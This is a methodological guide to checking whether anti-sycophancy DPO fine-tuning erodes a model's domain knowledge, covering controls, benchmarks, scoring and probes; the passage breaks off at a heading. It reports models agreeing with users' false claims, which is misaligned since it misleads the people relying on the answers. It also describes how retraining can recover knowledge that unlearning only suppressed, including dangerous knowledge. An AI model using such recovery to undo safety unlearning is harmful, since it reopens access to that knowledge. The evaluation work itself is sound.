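The published experiment closest to this design, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), included a control trained on shuffled pairs. Pandey fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions, with the user wrong in half and right in the other half. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey then checked whether a probe trained on the model's internal states to tell users' false claims from true ones still recognised plain false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Mistral's probe scored 0.844 before fine-tuning, 0.836 after it and 0.843 after fine-tuning on shuffled pairs. Gemma's scored 0.674, 0.648 and 0.676. All the changes were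 within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set beforehand.

This is encouraging evidence that the models can still detect false statements internally, but weak evidence about whether they can supply a drug dose. Pandey also trained each version only once.

A shuffled run is an imperfect control because its pushes largely cancel, so it moves the model less than real preferences do. If narrow DPO loses 4 points of pharmacology and shuffled DPO loses none, the team still can't tell whether learning to disagree caused the loss or whether any consistent push of that size would have. Training on fully reversed labels would help, since those pushes are consistent too. When Blank and colleagues did this with one part of the Olmo 3 data, the original labels produced a sycophancy rate of 35% and the reversed labels 0.6%. If the invented team's reversed run also lost 4 points of pharmacology, the new willingness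 to correct users could hardly be the cause.

The broad pairs need checking too, because even a varied set can train in behaviour that nobody intended. The Olmo 3 pairs made a model more sycophantic without openly rewarding it for giving in, and Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Most of the effect came from pairs in which a large, more sycophantic Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small, less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answer. The invented team should have the same models write its narrow and broad pairs, and measure sycophancy after both runs.

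Each of the four training conditions needs to be run with several seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they had spent weeks building new datasets to fix differences that were probably noise. Those were SFT runs in Greek, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for DPO. The variation between seeds can also differ from one recipe to another. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two fine-tuning recipes on the same trivia questions and reports accuracies of 52.0% to 52.2% over three seeds of one, and 66.5% to 69.9% over four seeds of the other.

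DPO's effect can be stable across seeds, at least for some outcomes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) repeated an SFT-then-DPO pipeline with five seeds and subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score for each seed. These gains varied across seeds by much less than their average size. The invented team also uses five seeds, which makes 20 training runs. Pandey's runs took 30 to 60 minutes each on one GPU, so at the same rate per preference pair, all 20 would need roughly 50 to 100 GPU-hours.

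A single run per condition cannot separate the effect of an unlucky seed from an effect of the data. The usual sign of this problem is a difference of several points that disappears or changes sign after retraining the same model.

### Step 3: Compare runs at equal behaviour change

A run that changed nothing also forgets nothing. If the team compares all its models after one pass through the data, the method that learned least may look safest. Some invented results show how this happens:

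| Run | Passes through the data | Gives in when a user objects | Change in pharmacology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow DPO | 1 | 10% | −2.0 |
| SFT | 1 | 22% | −1.0 |
| SFT | 3 | 10% | −3.5 |

After one pass, the SFT model has lost half as much pharmacology knowledge as the DPO model, but its behaviour has also improved much less. By the time it reaches the same 10%, it has lost more than the DPO model. Comparing the models at equal steps shows what happens under a fixed recipe, while comparing them at equal behaviour shows how much knowledge is lost for a given improvement. The team should report both, which requires saving each model at intervals during training.

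Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a more thorough version of this comparison. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each training method, plotted performance on the new task against performance on older ones, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers preserved more of the old skills than SFT at the same performance on the new task. SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model, behaved like SFT when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. That result seems to conflict with the evidence that DPO causes less forgetting than SFT. Thede and colleagues matched their two methods on examples and learning rate, but not on how much the models had learned, so some of DPO's advantage in their study could come from learning less. SimPO also differs enough from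 DPO that its result doesn't settle the question for DPO.

The invented team has to measure behaviour well to match runs on it. Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 objections, ranging from mild doubt to demands that the model admit its mistake, because models give in to some wordings much more often than others. Results depend even more on the choice of test. On their test, sycophancy in Olmo 3 rose by 20 points during DPO. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports rises during the same stage of 3.3 points on mathematical and medical questions and 2.2 points on a test of agreement with opinions. The team therefore picks two tests in advance.

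The test also checks that the model still accepts corrections when the user is right. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports two separate measures: the accuracy a model loses when users suggest wrong answers, and the average change in accuracy over all kinds of suggestion. The second measure reveals when a model does well on the first only because it has become stubborn.

Training statistics can't replace these tests. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model steadily improved at ranking its DPO training pairs, but on one of the two datasets it still missed the target rate for endorsing users' actions on new prompts.

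The shuffled and broad runs will probably never reach the 10% target, so the team needs another measure for them and could use the KL divergence from the starting model. The team lets the starting model answer a fixed set of prompts, then measures how much less probable each trained model makes those answers, per token. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of divergence, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting well in a small image network (a curve through the points explained 96% of the variation) and fairly well in language models (71%). In the image network, the size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of 48 fine-tuning settings produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and that the model's helpfulness collapsed beyond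 0.3.

Matching on divergence can also hide the effect the team is looking for. If narrow pairs do more harm because they move the model further, a comparison at equal divergence will show no difference. The team should therefore compare the runs at equal steps as well.

The team chooses checkpoints by behaviour alone, using objections and questions that it doesn't reuse in the final report. If it looks at the pharmacology scores while choosing, it will favour checkpoints that happened to score well. If a team has compared methods only at equal numbers of training steps, a plot of knowledge loss against behaviour change usually shows it, because the methods that seem safe cluster where both are near zero.

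### Step 4: Choose the fields

To pharmacology, contract law and organic chemistry, the team adds a fourth subject, general knowledge of the kind the pairs contain but with different facts. The four subjects range from near to far from the training pairs. General knowledge is nearest, pharmacology shares some everyday health vocabulary with the science pairs, contract law shares less, and organic chemistry, with its structures and multi-step mechanisms, looks furthest away. This order is only a guess. Kim and colleagues found that pairs whose vocabulary resembled the test questions did no more damage than others, so the team should test whether distance matters. An equal loss in all four subjects would point to a general cause, such as oversized training steps.

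Before training, the team searches the preference pairs for drug names, legal terms and reagents, and replaces any pair that touches any of the three fields. Otherwise DPO may teach the model domain facts when the training is meant to change only its behaviour. For this reason, Pandey took the training and test facts from separate parts of the same trivia collection.

A model's score in one field can only be compared with its score in the same field before training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested them on news. Before any fine-tuning, a judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human ones 45% of the time on Reddit and 16% of the time on news. Someone who saw only the scores after training might attribute this existing 29-point gap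 to preference tuning.

Within each field the team needs rare facts as well as common ones, since weakly held knowledge is likely to go first:

- **Pharmacology.** That naloxone reverses an opioid overdose is common knowledge. That the antiviral brivudine can make the cancer drug fluorouracil lethal is much less so.
- **Contract law.** Every textbook explains consideration. Fewer texts work through what happens under American commercial law when two merchants exchange forms with conflicting terms.
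- **Organic chemistry.** An SN2 reaction inverts the configuration at a carbon atom, as every student learns. The steps of a Favorskii rearrangement are more obscure.

If a model's training corpus is open, as Olmo 3's is, a team can count how often a fact appears in it. For most models, the practical approach is to ask the starting model each question ten times and sort the questions by how often it answers correctly.

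Sorting the questions this way can create a false loss of accuracy. Suppose the starting model would answer each of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time. If the team asks each question once and keeps only those the model got right, it keeps about 60. When it asks those again, the model will get about 36 right, so accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 60% without any training. The team can avoid this by sorting the questions with one set of answers and measuring the baseline with a fresh set. If it doesn't, it will see a steep loss in every run, steepest among the questions the model found hard, even when the "after" model is an untouched copy of the starting model.

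A test made only of famous facts is too easy. Every run scores close to 100%, and the team concludes that nothing was lost, even if the model has lost more specialised knowledge.

### Step 5: Choose the questions

Many well-known benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest level anyone has reached and their differences are within the noise. They measure this by

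$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. To keep very large tests from dominating, they compute SE as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a test with 10,000 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, SE is 4.4 points, $R$ is 0.45 and $S$ is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. By this measure they found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated. Tests that experts had put together held up better. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 were private.

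*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months.

The invented team shouldn't simply follow them, because its model isn't at the frontier. A benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still suit one with 8 billion parameters, depending on the starting model's own score. A score of 96% could fall a long way, but the model answers most of those questions so confidently that its knowledge could weaken a good deal before any answer changed. A score near the floor can't fall much further. The team therefore looks for tests on which the starting model scores between 40% and 80%.

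For medicine, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) is a good example of a test past its prime at the top. The company stopped running these exam questions on new models after the top three scored between 96.3% and 96.6%. Pharmacology has more specialised options:

- *RxSafeBench* (2025) contains 1,063 cases about drugs a patient should not take and 1,380 about drug interactions. The best proprietary model scored 45.8% on the former and 30.4% on the latter, but those were models of GPT-4's generation, so the team has to find out where its own stands.
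- *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) took prescription-review questions from pharmacists' training textbooks, in multiple-choice and short-answer form, and had four experienced pharmacists check them.
- *DrugRAG* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on 225 pharmacy licensing questions, where GPT-4 scored 87% and Llama-2-70B-chat 48%. Questions at that level may still stretch a small model.
- Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, includes open-ended tasks on which models remain well spread out. GPT 5.2 had an average win rate of 0.62 against other models, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had 0.40.

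In law, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) scored within 0.3 points of each other in October 2026, at about 88.5%. *PRBench* (2025) is more useful for free-text answers. Its expert-written criteria score legal accuracy separately from other qualities, such as how the answer handles uncertainty. This suits the team because a model trained to correct people may express less doubt while stating the law just as accurately. *PLawBench* (2026), which also scores legal knowledge separately from procedure and strategy, counts 500 law tasks in PRBench. Only some of them will concern contracts, so the team will have to add its own contract tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) is far from saturated, with a best score of 27% at the end of October, but it has agents complete legal work with documents and spreadsheets, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of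 the law.

For organic chemistry, *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) has more than 10,000 expert-checked steps of reaction mechanisms, rated by difficulty, so the team can pick a range its model can partly handle. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces *FukuyamaBench*, which has 319 mechanism problems from undergraduate to research level. Nearly every model fails on two of its problem sets. An 8-billion-parameter model would fail them both before and after DPO, so those sets wouldn't show whether it had kept its knowledge. The benchmark's exact-match scoring can also mark a plausible alternative mechanism as wrong.

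The team writes each fact of its own as both a multiple-choice and a free-answer question. Multiple choice is cheap and easy to score, but guessing blurs it. If the model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among four options otherwise, its expected score is

$$k+\tfrac14(1-k)=\tfrac14+\tfrac34k$$

so a 4-point loss of knowledge shows up as 3 points. Multiple choice also asks only for recognition, whereas students ask the assistant to produce the answer. Free answers come closer to that, at the price of harder scoring.

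If test questions leaked into the pretraining data, both the starting model and the trained ones have seen them, and the comparison partly measures how well memorised wording survives. The team can detect this by rewording questions or changing the numbers in a calculation. A model that does far better on the original questions than on equivalent altered ones has probably seen the originals. Karouzos and colleagues chose Olmo 3 as one of their models because its pretraining data can be inspected.

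If test questions leak into the preference pairs, DPO teaches the model their answers, and the test no longer shows losses elsewhere in the field. This happens easily when a team builds its pairs from one public question set and tests on another that reuses some of its questions. If pharmacology scores rise unexpectedly after training on geography and sport, the team has reason to search the pairs again for test questions. The best protection is to have a pharmacist, a contract lawyer and a chemist write new questions, and to keep them offline.

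A saturated test can still give some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a model as a judge to compare pairs of correct solutions, then predicted from its verdicts how well each model would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming every model was average. The invented team could compare the working in answers that both versions got right. It should treat the verdicts only as a hint, because DPO changes style, which may affect the judge. Judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models, which solved problems differently from earlier ones.

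### Step 6: Fix prompts, decoding and scoring before training

The team now fixes and records everything that could affect a model's score: the exact wording of each question, the chat format, whether the model reasons before it answers, the length limit, and how the software picks each token. Always taking the most probable token gives nearly repeatable answers. Random sampling is closer to ordinary use but needs several answers per question. Whichever method it chooses, the team uses the same settings for every model, as Thede and colleagues did.

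The domain questions should not contain a user's opinion. A question such as "I think brivudine is safe with fluorouracil, isn't it?" tests both knowledge of pharmacology and the tendency to agree with the user, which DPO has just changed. The trained model could score higher on it because it agrees less often, even if it has lost some knowledge of pharmacology.

Scoring rules deserve the most suspicion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for the answer on a specified final line, scored that line first, and recorded how often it was missing. The line was missing from 41% of answers in the seed that scored 68.7, but from only 10% and 3% in the other two, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. They also recorded how many answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, which can happen more often if DPO makes a model wordier. For logic questions, they averaged the accuracy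 on each of three labels, because a model that always gave the most common label would otherwise have scored 67%. The invented team records the same things and saves every answer in full so that it can investigate any fall in scores later.

Experts write the marking criteria for free-text answers before anyone sees an output. The graders, human or machine, see the answers in random order and don't know which model wrote which.

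The team then checks the test before using it on the real model. It runs the full test twice on the starting model, and the two results should differ by no more than the expected noise. It also deliberately overtrains a throwaway model, using a large learning rate and many passes over the data, and runs the test on that. If the throwaway model scores about the same as the starting model, the questions are too easy or the scoring is too lenient, and a good score for the real model would be weak evidence that it kept its domain knowledge.

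Teams rarely score models by different rules on purpose. More often, they notice after training that the answer-reading software is rejecting good answers, adjust it, and rescore only the new model. The new model's measured accuracy then rises even though its saved answers haven't changed. If a scoring rule has to change, the team should rescore every run, including the starting model, and report the results under both the old and new rules.

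## Telling erased knowledge from a changed way of answering

Suppose the invented team finds that narrow DPO has lowered the model's accuracy in pharmacology from 68% to 61%. The model may have lost some facts, or it may still have them but refuse or hedge when asked. It may also answer as well as before, but in a format the scoring software can't parse. All three cases would produce the same score, but the remedy could range from correcting a line of the scoring software to discarding the model.

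The checks that distinguish erased knowledge from a changed way of answering range from an afternoon's reading to another round of training, and the quicker ones are often enough. The team also runs every check on the starting model, because Calderon and colleagues found that ordinary models already fail to recall many facts they store. Only a change in the gap between what the model stores and what it recalls can be due to DPO.

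### Reading the wrong answers

A pharmacist first reads about 50 answers that were right before DPO and wrong after it, and a similar number that went the other way. Some answers change in each direction by chance, so reading only the losses would make random changes look like damage from DPO.

In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) show what such reading can reveal. They introduced RoPO, a method meant to prevent losses of this kind, and compared it with DPO and related methods. They trained Llama-3-8B on the practice questions of eight commonsense tests, then applied general SFT and preference training. The table shows accuracy on all eight tests and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and R-DPO adds a penalty for length.

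| Model | Average of eight tests | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Before general training | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| After SFT and KTO | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| After SFT and SimPO | 70.5 | 33.6 |
| After SFT and R-DPO | 70.4 | 25.3 |

When Yang and colleagues looked at some of the answers, they found that models had written out the content of an option instead of choosing the option, or had replied "Sorry, I don't know."

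The BoolQ scores point the same way. A model that had forgotten everything could still guess, and would get about half of the questions right. A score of 25.3% therefore can't come from ignorance alone. If the scorer can read a share $r$ of the answers, and a share $a$ of those are right, the score is

$$s=r\,a$$

If the R-DPO model was still right 74.2% of the time, its score of 25.3% means the scorer could read only about a third of its answers. Even if the readable answers were no more accurate than guesses, the scorer could read only about half of all its answers.

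The researchers concluded that the models had forgotten the task format and understood questions less well. They didn't report how many answers failed for each reason, so we can't tell how much factual knowledge the models also lost. The drop with plain DPO was small, at 1.2 points, and includes any harm done by the SFT stage before it.

### Scoring the same answers twice

If reading turns up good answers marked wrong, the team rescores all the saved answers with a more lenient parser, the software that extracts the answer from the model's output. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) reports that this changed the verdict on a DPO model. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, first by SFT and then by DPO, to decline questions nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise. The model had to give its decision on a labelled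 line. The strict parser accepted only the label "DECISION:", while the lenient one also accepted "RESPONSE:" and a few equivalents.

| Parser | Unreadable after SFT | Unreadable after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| Meaning-based | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The DPO model had switched to an equivalent label, so it looked badly damaged when judged by the strict parser. Aggarwal notes that anyone relying on that figure would have discarded a working model. On a knowledge test, a 10.4-point increase in unreadable answers would lower the score by about 8 points if the model would otherwise have got 80% of those answers right, even if it had lost no knowledge.

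A lenient parser can err in the other direction by crediting answers the model never gave. Aggarwal's parser accepted only an explicit label followed by a decision and didn't guess a decision from surrounding prose. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that read images, first used simple pattern matching to find an option letter, then used GPT-4o mini to read only the answers where that failed. Anything still unclear counted as wrong. Whichever design the team picks, it applies both scorers to every run and has a person check a sample of the answers where the scorers disagree.

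### Counting refusals and hedges

Next the team counts how often the model declines to answer or hedges so heavily that it commits to nothing. "Naloxone, though a pharmacist should confirm" is an answer, while "several drugs might be suitable" isn't. The team can then split accuracy into three parts, shown here with invented figures:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the scorer can read | 99% | 95% |
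| Readable answers that commit to something | 98% | 93% |
| Committed answers that are right | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy (the product) | 67.9% | 61.0% |

If only the third line had changed, accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point instead of 7. But that line can make the model look better than it is, because the model may now decline exactly the questions whose answers it no longer knows. The team therefore asks the declined questions again, tells both models to give their best answer even if unsure, and compares the results.

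A model can count refusals, hedged answers and unreadable answers if the same judge handles every run. Thede and colleagues measured each of these separately and compared ten judge models. The measured changes varied between judges by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

Refusals and unreadable answers need separate counts. In one of Aggarwal's tests, the SFT model answered 95.8% of 48 answerable questions about the future, and the DPO model answered 79.2%. The parser couldn't read the DPO model's remaining answers, but none of them were refusals. Counting them as refusals would have made it seem that DPO had made the model too cautious.

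### Scoring the options directly

For multiple-choice questions, the team can skip the written answer and read the probability the model gives each option letter. If the right letter still gets the highest probability as often as before, the model can still recognise the right answer, and the problem is in how it writes the answer. This check takes little work, but it can fail badly after DPO.

The software usually reads the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token of the reply and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001. After rescaling, A has 40% and looks like a moderately confident choice, although there was a 99.9% chance that the model would begin with something else, such as "Good question".

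*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which the prompt quoted an exam question and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. In 118 of 120 cases, the model's most probable first token was an answer letter for the exam question. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about $10^{-15}$, but the software still returned a forecast each time.

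On a larger set of questions, such forecasts from three Qwen models predicted the reader's success no better than chance, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose to 0.62 when the researchers began each model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability on the permitted options, and treat a median below one half as a warning. The invented team does this for both models and starts each reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is". A high total doesn't guarantee that the first token shows the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option letter but not the model's choice.

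### Changing the prompt

If the options test also shows a loss, or the questions need free answers, the team adds about five worked examples to the prompt. These show the expected format and make clear that a direct answer is wanted, but they must not contain the facts being tested. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied forgetting as a change in which task a model infers from its prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. Thede and colleagues list the Kotha study under instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence about DPO.

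The prompt should also give the model space to reason. When Aggarwal's format had no place for reasoning, the trained models stopped reasoning, and their accuracy on answerable questions was 46% to 78%, compared with 89% to 99% when the format had a place for it. DPO can have a similar effect by itself. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO shortened a model's answers, which already omitted their reasoning, while average scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

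Giving the model the first token of the right answer is a stronger hint. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this on 16 instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the hint corrected many errors. The study excluded one-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer. Even for longer answers, the first token rules out most alternatives, so models will recover some answers by inference or luck. The useful measure is therefore how much more the hint helps after DPO than before.

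### Sampling several answers

A model can give a wrong answer even when it assigns substantial probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 968 cases in which a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model put at least 20% of its probability on a correct first token. The model still answered wrongly in 128 of them. In such failures, larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on the wrong token than smaller ones did, while size made little difference in models without instruction tuning.

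The team therefore asks each free-answer question ten times with random sampling. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

The chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 89% when the probability $p$ of a right answer on each try is 0.2, and 18% when $p$ is 0.02. The team shouldn't use this measure for questions with four options, because ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. The team also records how often the right answer appears. If that falls from seven times in ten to three, the model's knowledge has weakened, even though the fact isn't gone.

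### Probing internal states

The next check needs access to the weights. The team trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations, then tests it on unseen facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared this kind of internal scoring with measures based on what models say or how probable they find each answer. In three models, internal scoring found more knowledge than any of the outside measures, with an average relative gap of 40%. A gap of that size after DPO would therefore be unremarkable by itself, but if it had been only 10% before, the increase would suggest that DPO had suppressed some of the model's knowledge.

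Probes need a control with shuffled labels, because a flexible probe may learn patterns of its own. A second 2026 paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, includes one. A failed probe also doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes detect only what reaches the internal states while the model processes a question. Probes did poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, but people could still extract the supposedly removed information with the right prompts.

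### Retraining briefly

The most informative check also takes the most work. The team retrains the model on some of the pharmacology facts and tests whether others return. If the two groups of facts are unrelated, retraining can't teach the model the ones it is tested on and can only restore access to knowledge the model still has.

The design comes from Deeb and Roger:

1. Split the pharmacology questions at random, with four-fifths for retraining and one-fifth for testing. Include questions the model still answers correctly, because a set made up only of its latest mistakes would improve by chance on a second attempt.
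2. Remove related facts from one side. If the retraining set says that brivudine is dangerous with fluorouracil, the test set shouldn't ask about the same pair.
3. Retrain the DPO model briefly.
4. Retrain the starting model in exactly the same way.
5. Compare the two on the test questions.

Retraining the starting model shows how much comes simply from practising the format. Deeb and Roger measured recovery as the accuracy of the treated model after retraining divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. This works for large losses, but it flatters a small one. If the starting model scores 70% and the DPO model 60%, the ratio is already 86% before any retraining. For DPO, a better measure is the share of the gap that closes:

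$$1-\frac{A'_{\text{start}}-A'_{\text{DPO}}}{A_{\text{start}}-A_{\text{DPO}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy before retraining and $A'$ is accuracy after it. If retraining takes the starting model to 72% and the DPO model to 71%, 90% of the gap has closed. If the DPO model reaches only 62%, none of the gap has closed.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed most clearly that a model's accuracy can fall sharply while its knowledge stays almost intact. They taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

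The table shows this alongside two other sets of experiments. The last three rows come from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which used a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Cause of the fall | Retraining data | Accuracy: original, after the fall, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | SFT on new people | Half of the old questions | Nearly 100%, about 20%, 96% |
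| Deeb and Roger | Three unlearning methods | Four-fifths of the target facts | Recovered to at least 88% of the retrained original |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO, low learning rate | The removed text itself | 78.9%, 51.0%, 82.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO, high learning rate | The removed text itself | 78.9%, 37.8%, 57.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Unlearning limited to influential weights | Unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% |

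The 88% in the second row applies to facts from pretraining. For facts added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods left less than 35% recoverable. The NPO rows are weaker evidence that knowledge survived than they look, because the model was retrained on the text it was meant to forget. This may have taught it some of the material again, which would explain how accuracy ended up above its original level. But the same retraining failed to repair the model trained at the high learning rate, so harsh settings seem to cause deeper damage. Xu and colleagues also found that prompts with five examples could fail to recover knowledge where retraining succeeded.

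Training on unrelated data is a cleaner test because it can't teach the lost facts, but it works more slowly, and a failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in a small, fully readable network, training on unrelated material restored removed concepts by moving the weights almost straight back along the path they took during removal.

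Palit and colleagues offer an explanation of why so much can return. They split the change in a model's token scores for an old fact $a$ into

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

where $t$ is the training step, $c$ is the average change over facts of the same type, and $v_a$ is the part specific to that fact. In a small model trained on invented biographies, subtracting $c$ removed the sudden collapse and left only a slow decline. The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared, and the lasting loss came from the specific changes.

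They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered as it learnt the new ones, even though the training never repeated an old fact. Recall later declined slowly. When the documents described real products, recall didn't recover by itself. Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

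All of these results, including those for NPO, DPO's closest relative, come from SFT or unlearning, so they may not carry over to DPO. Palit and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery in the product experiment to a shared pattern, because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Narrow preference pairs also share a pattern, because they all reward the same behaviour. If the mechanism holds for DPO, narrow training might suppress knowledge in a way that doesn't fade with further steps, but this is conjecture.

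Retraining can help show whether DPO erased knowledge or only changed how the model answers, but it doesn't necessarily fix the model. Because it is a round of SFT, it could bring back the flattery that DPO removed, so the team has to measure behaviour again before keeping the retrained model.

### From results to diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Strict score falls, meaning-based score holds | The scorer can't read the new format |
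| Refusals or hedges rise, and accuracy holds when the model must answer | The model is more reluctant, and the knowledge is intact |
| Written answers get worse, but option scores hold with most of the probability on the options | The model still recognises the answer but states it differently or not at all |
| Plain questions fail, but worked examples or room to reason restore the score | Suppressed knowledge that a prompt can reach |
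| The right answer still turns up in samples, but less often | Weakened knowledge |
| No prompt helps, but retraining on other facts closes the gap | Suppressed knowledge that prompts don't reach |
| Common facts return after retraining and rare ones don't | Suppression together with some real loss |
| Nothing helps, including retraining at several learning rates | Consistent with erased knowledge, but not proof |

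Real results will often fit more than one row. The last row is not proof, because retraining can fail to recover hidden facts. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, since recovering one would not help recover the others. They tested a mild version of this by making a model hide some invented birthdays but not others, and retraining still raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%.

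### Who is harmed by suppressed knowledge

For people who depend on a model's expertise, suppressing knowledge does the same immediate harm as erasing it. A student who asks about brivudine and gets an evasive or wrong reply isn't helped if the right answer is still in the weights. The difference matters to the developer, who may be able to restore suppressed knowledge with a better prompt or a little more training, but would have to teach the model erased knowledge again. If the model needs five worked examples to give the right answer, the developer has to put them before every user's question.

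When the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, a model that has only stopped volunteering the information may look safe in a test, but anyone with the weights can try the recovery methods above. DPO can produce such a model. One of the methods compared in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses DPO to reward the model for replying "I don't know" to questions about the material it is meant to forget, which doesn't require it to lose the answer.

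Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the two should share no information:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

The weights would then be the same, apart from chance differences, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. One successful recovery shows that a model falls short of this standard, but no number of failed attempts can prove that the model meets it, since a better attempt might succeed. Tests run before an attack only roughly predict how much knowledge it will recover. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), a measure of how accessible the knowledge still was inside unlearned models correlated at only 0.35 with how much of it came back after retraining. Harsher training tends to damage the model's other abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*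 (2025) tested six methods, two of them based on NPO, and concluded that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much.

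## Deciding whether a measured change is a real loss

Most runs will change scores by less than the 7 points in the last example, and chance alone could produce many of these smaller changes. Suppose the invented team asks the starting model and one narrow DPO model the same 1,000 pharmacology questions and gets the counts below, which are also invented.

| | Right after DPO | Wrong after DPO | Total |
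|---|---|---|---|
| Right before DPO | 660 | 60 | 720 |
| Wrong before DPO | 45 | 235 | 280 |
| Total | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, from 72.0% to 70.5%. Before training, the team decided to accept a loss of up to 2 points, and the measured loss is within that limit. However, another 1,000 questions might have given a different figure, so the team needs to estimate how much the loss would vary from one set of questions to another.

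### What "no significant drop" leaves open

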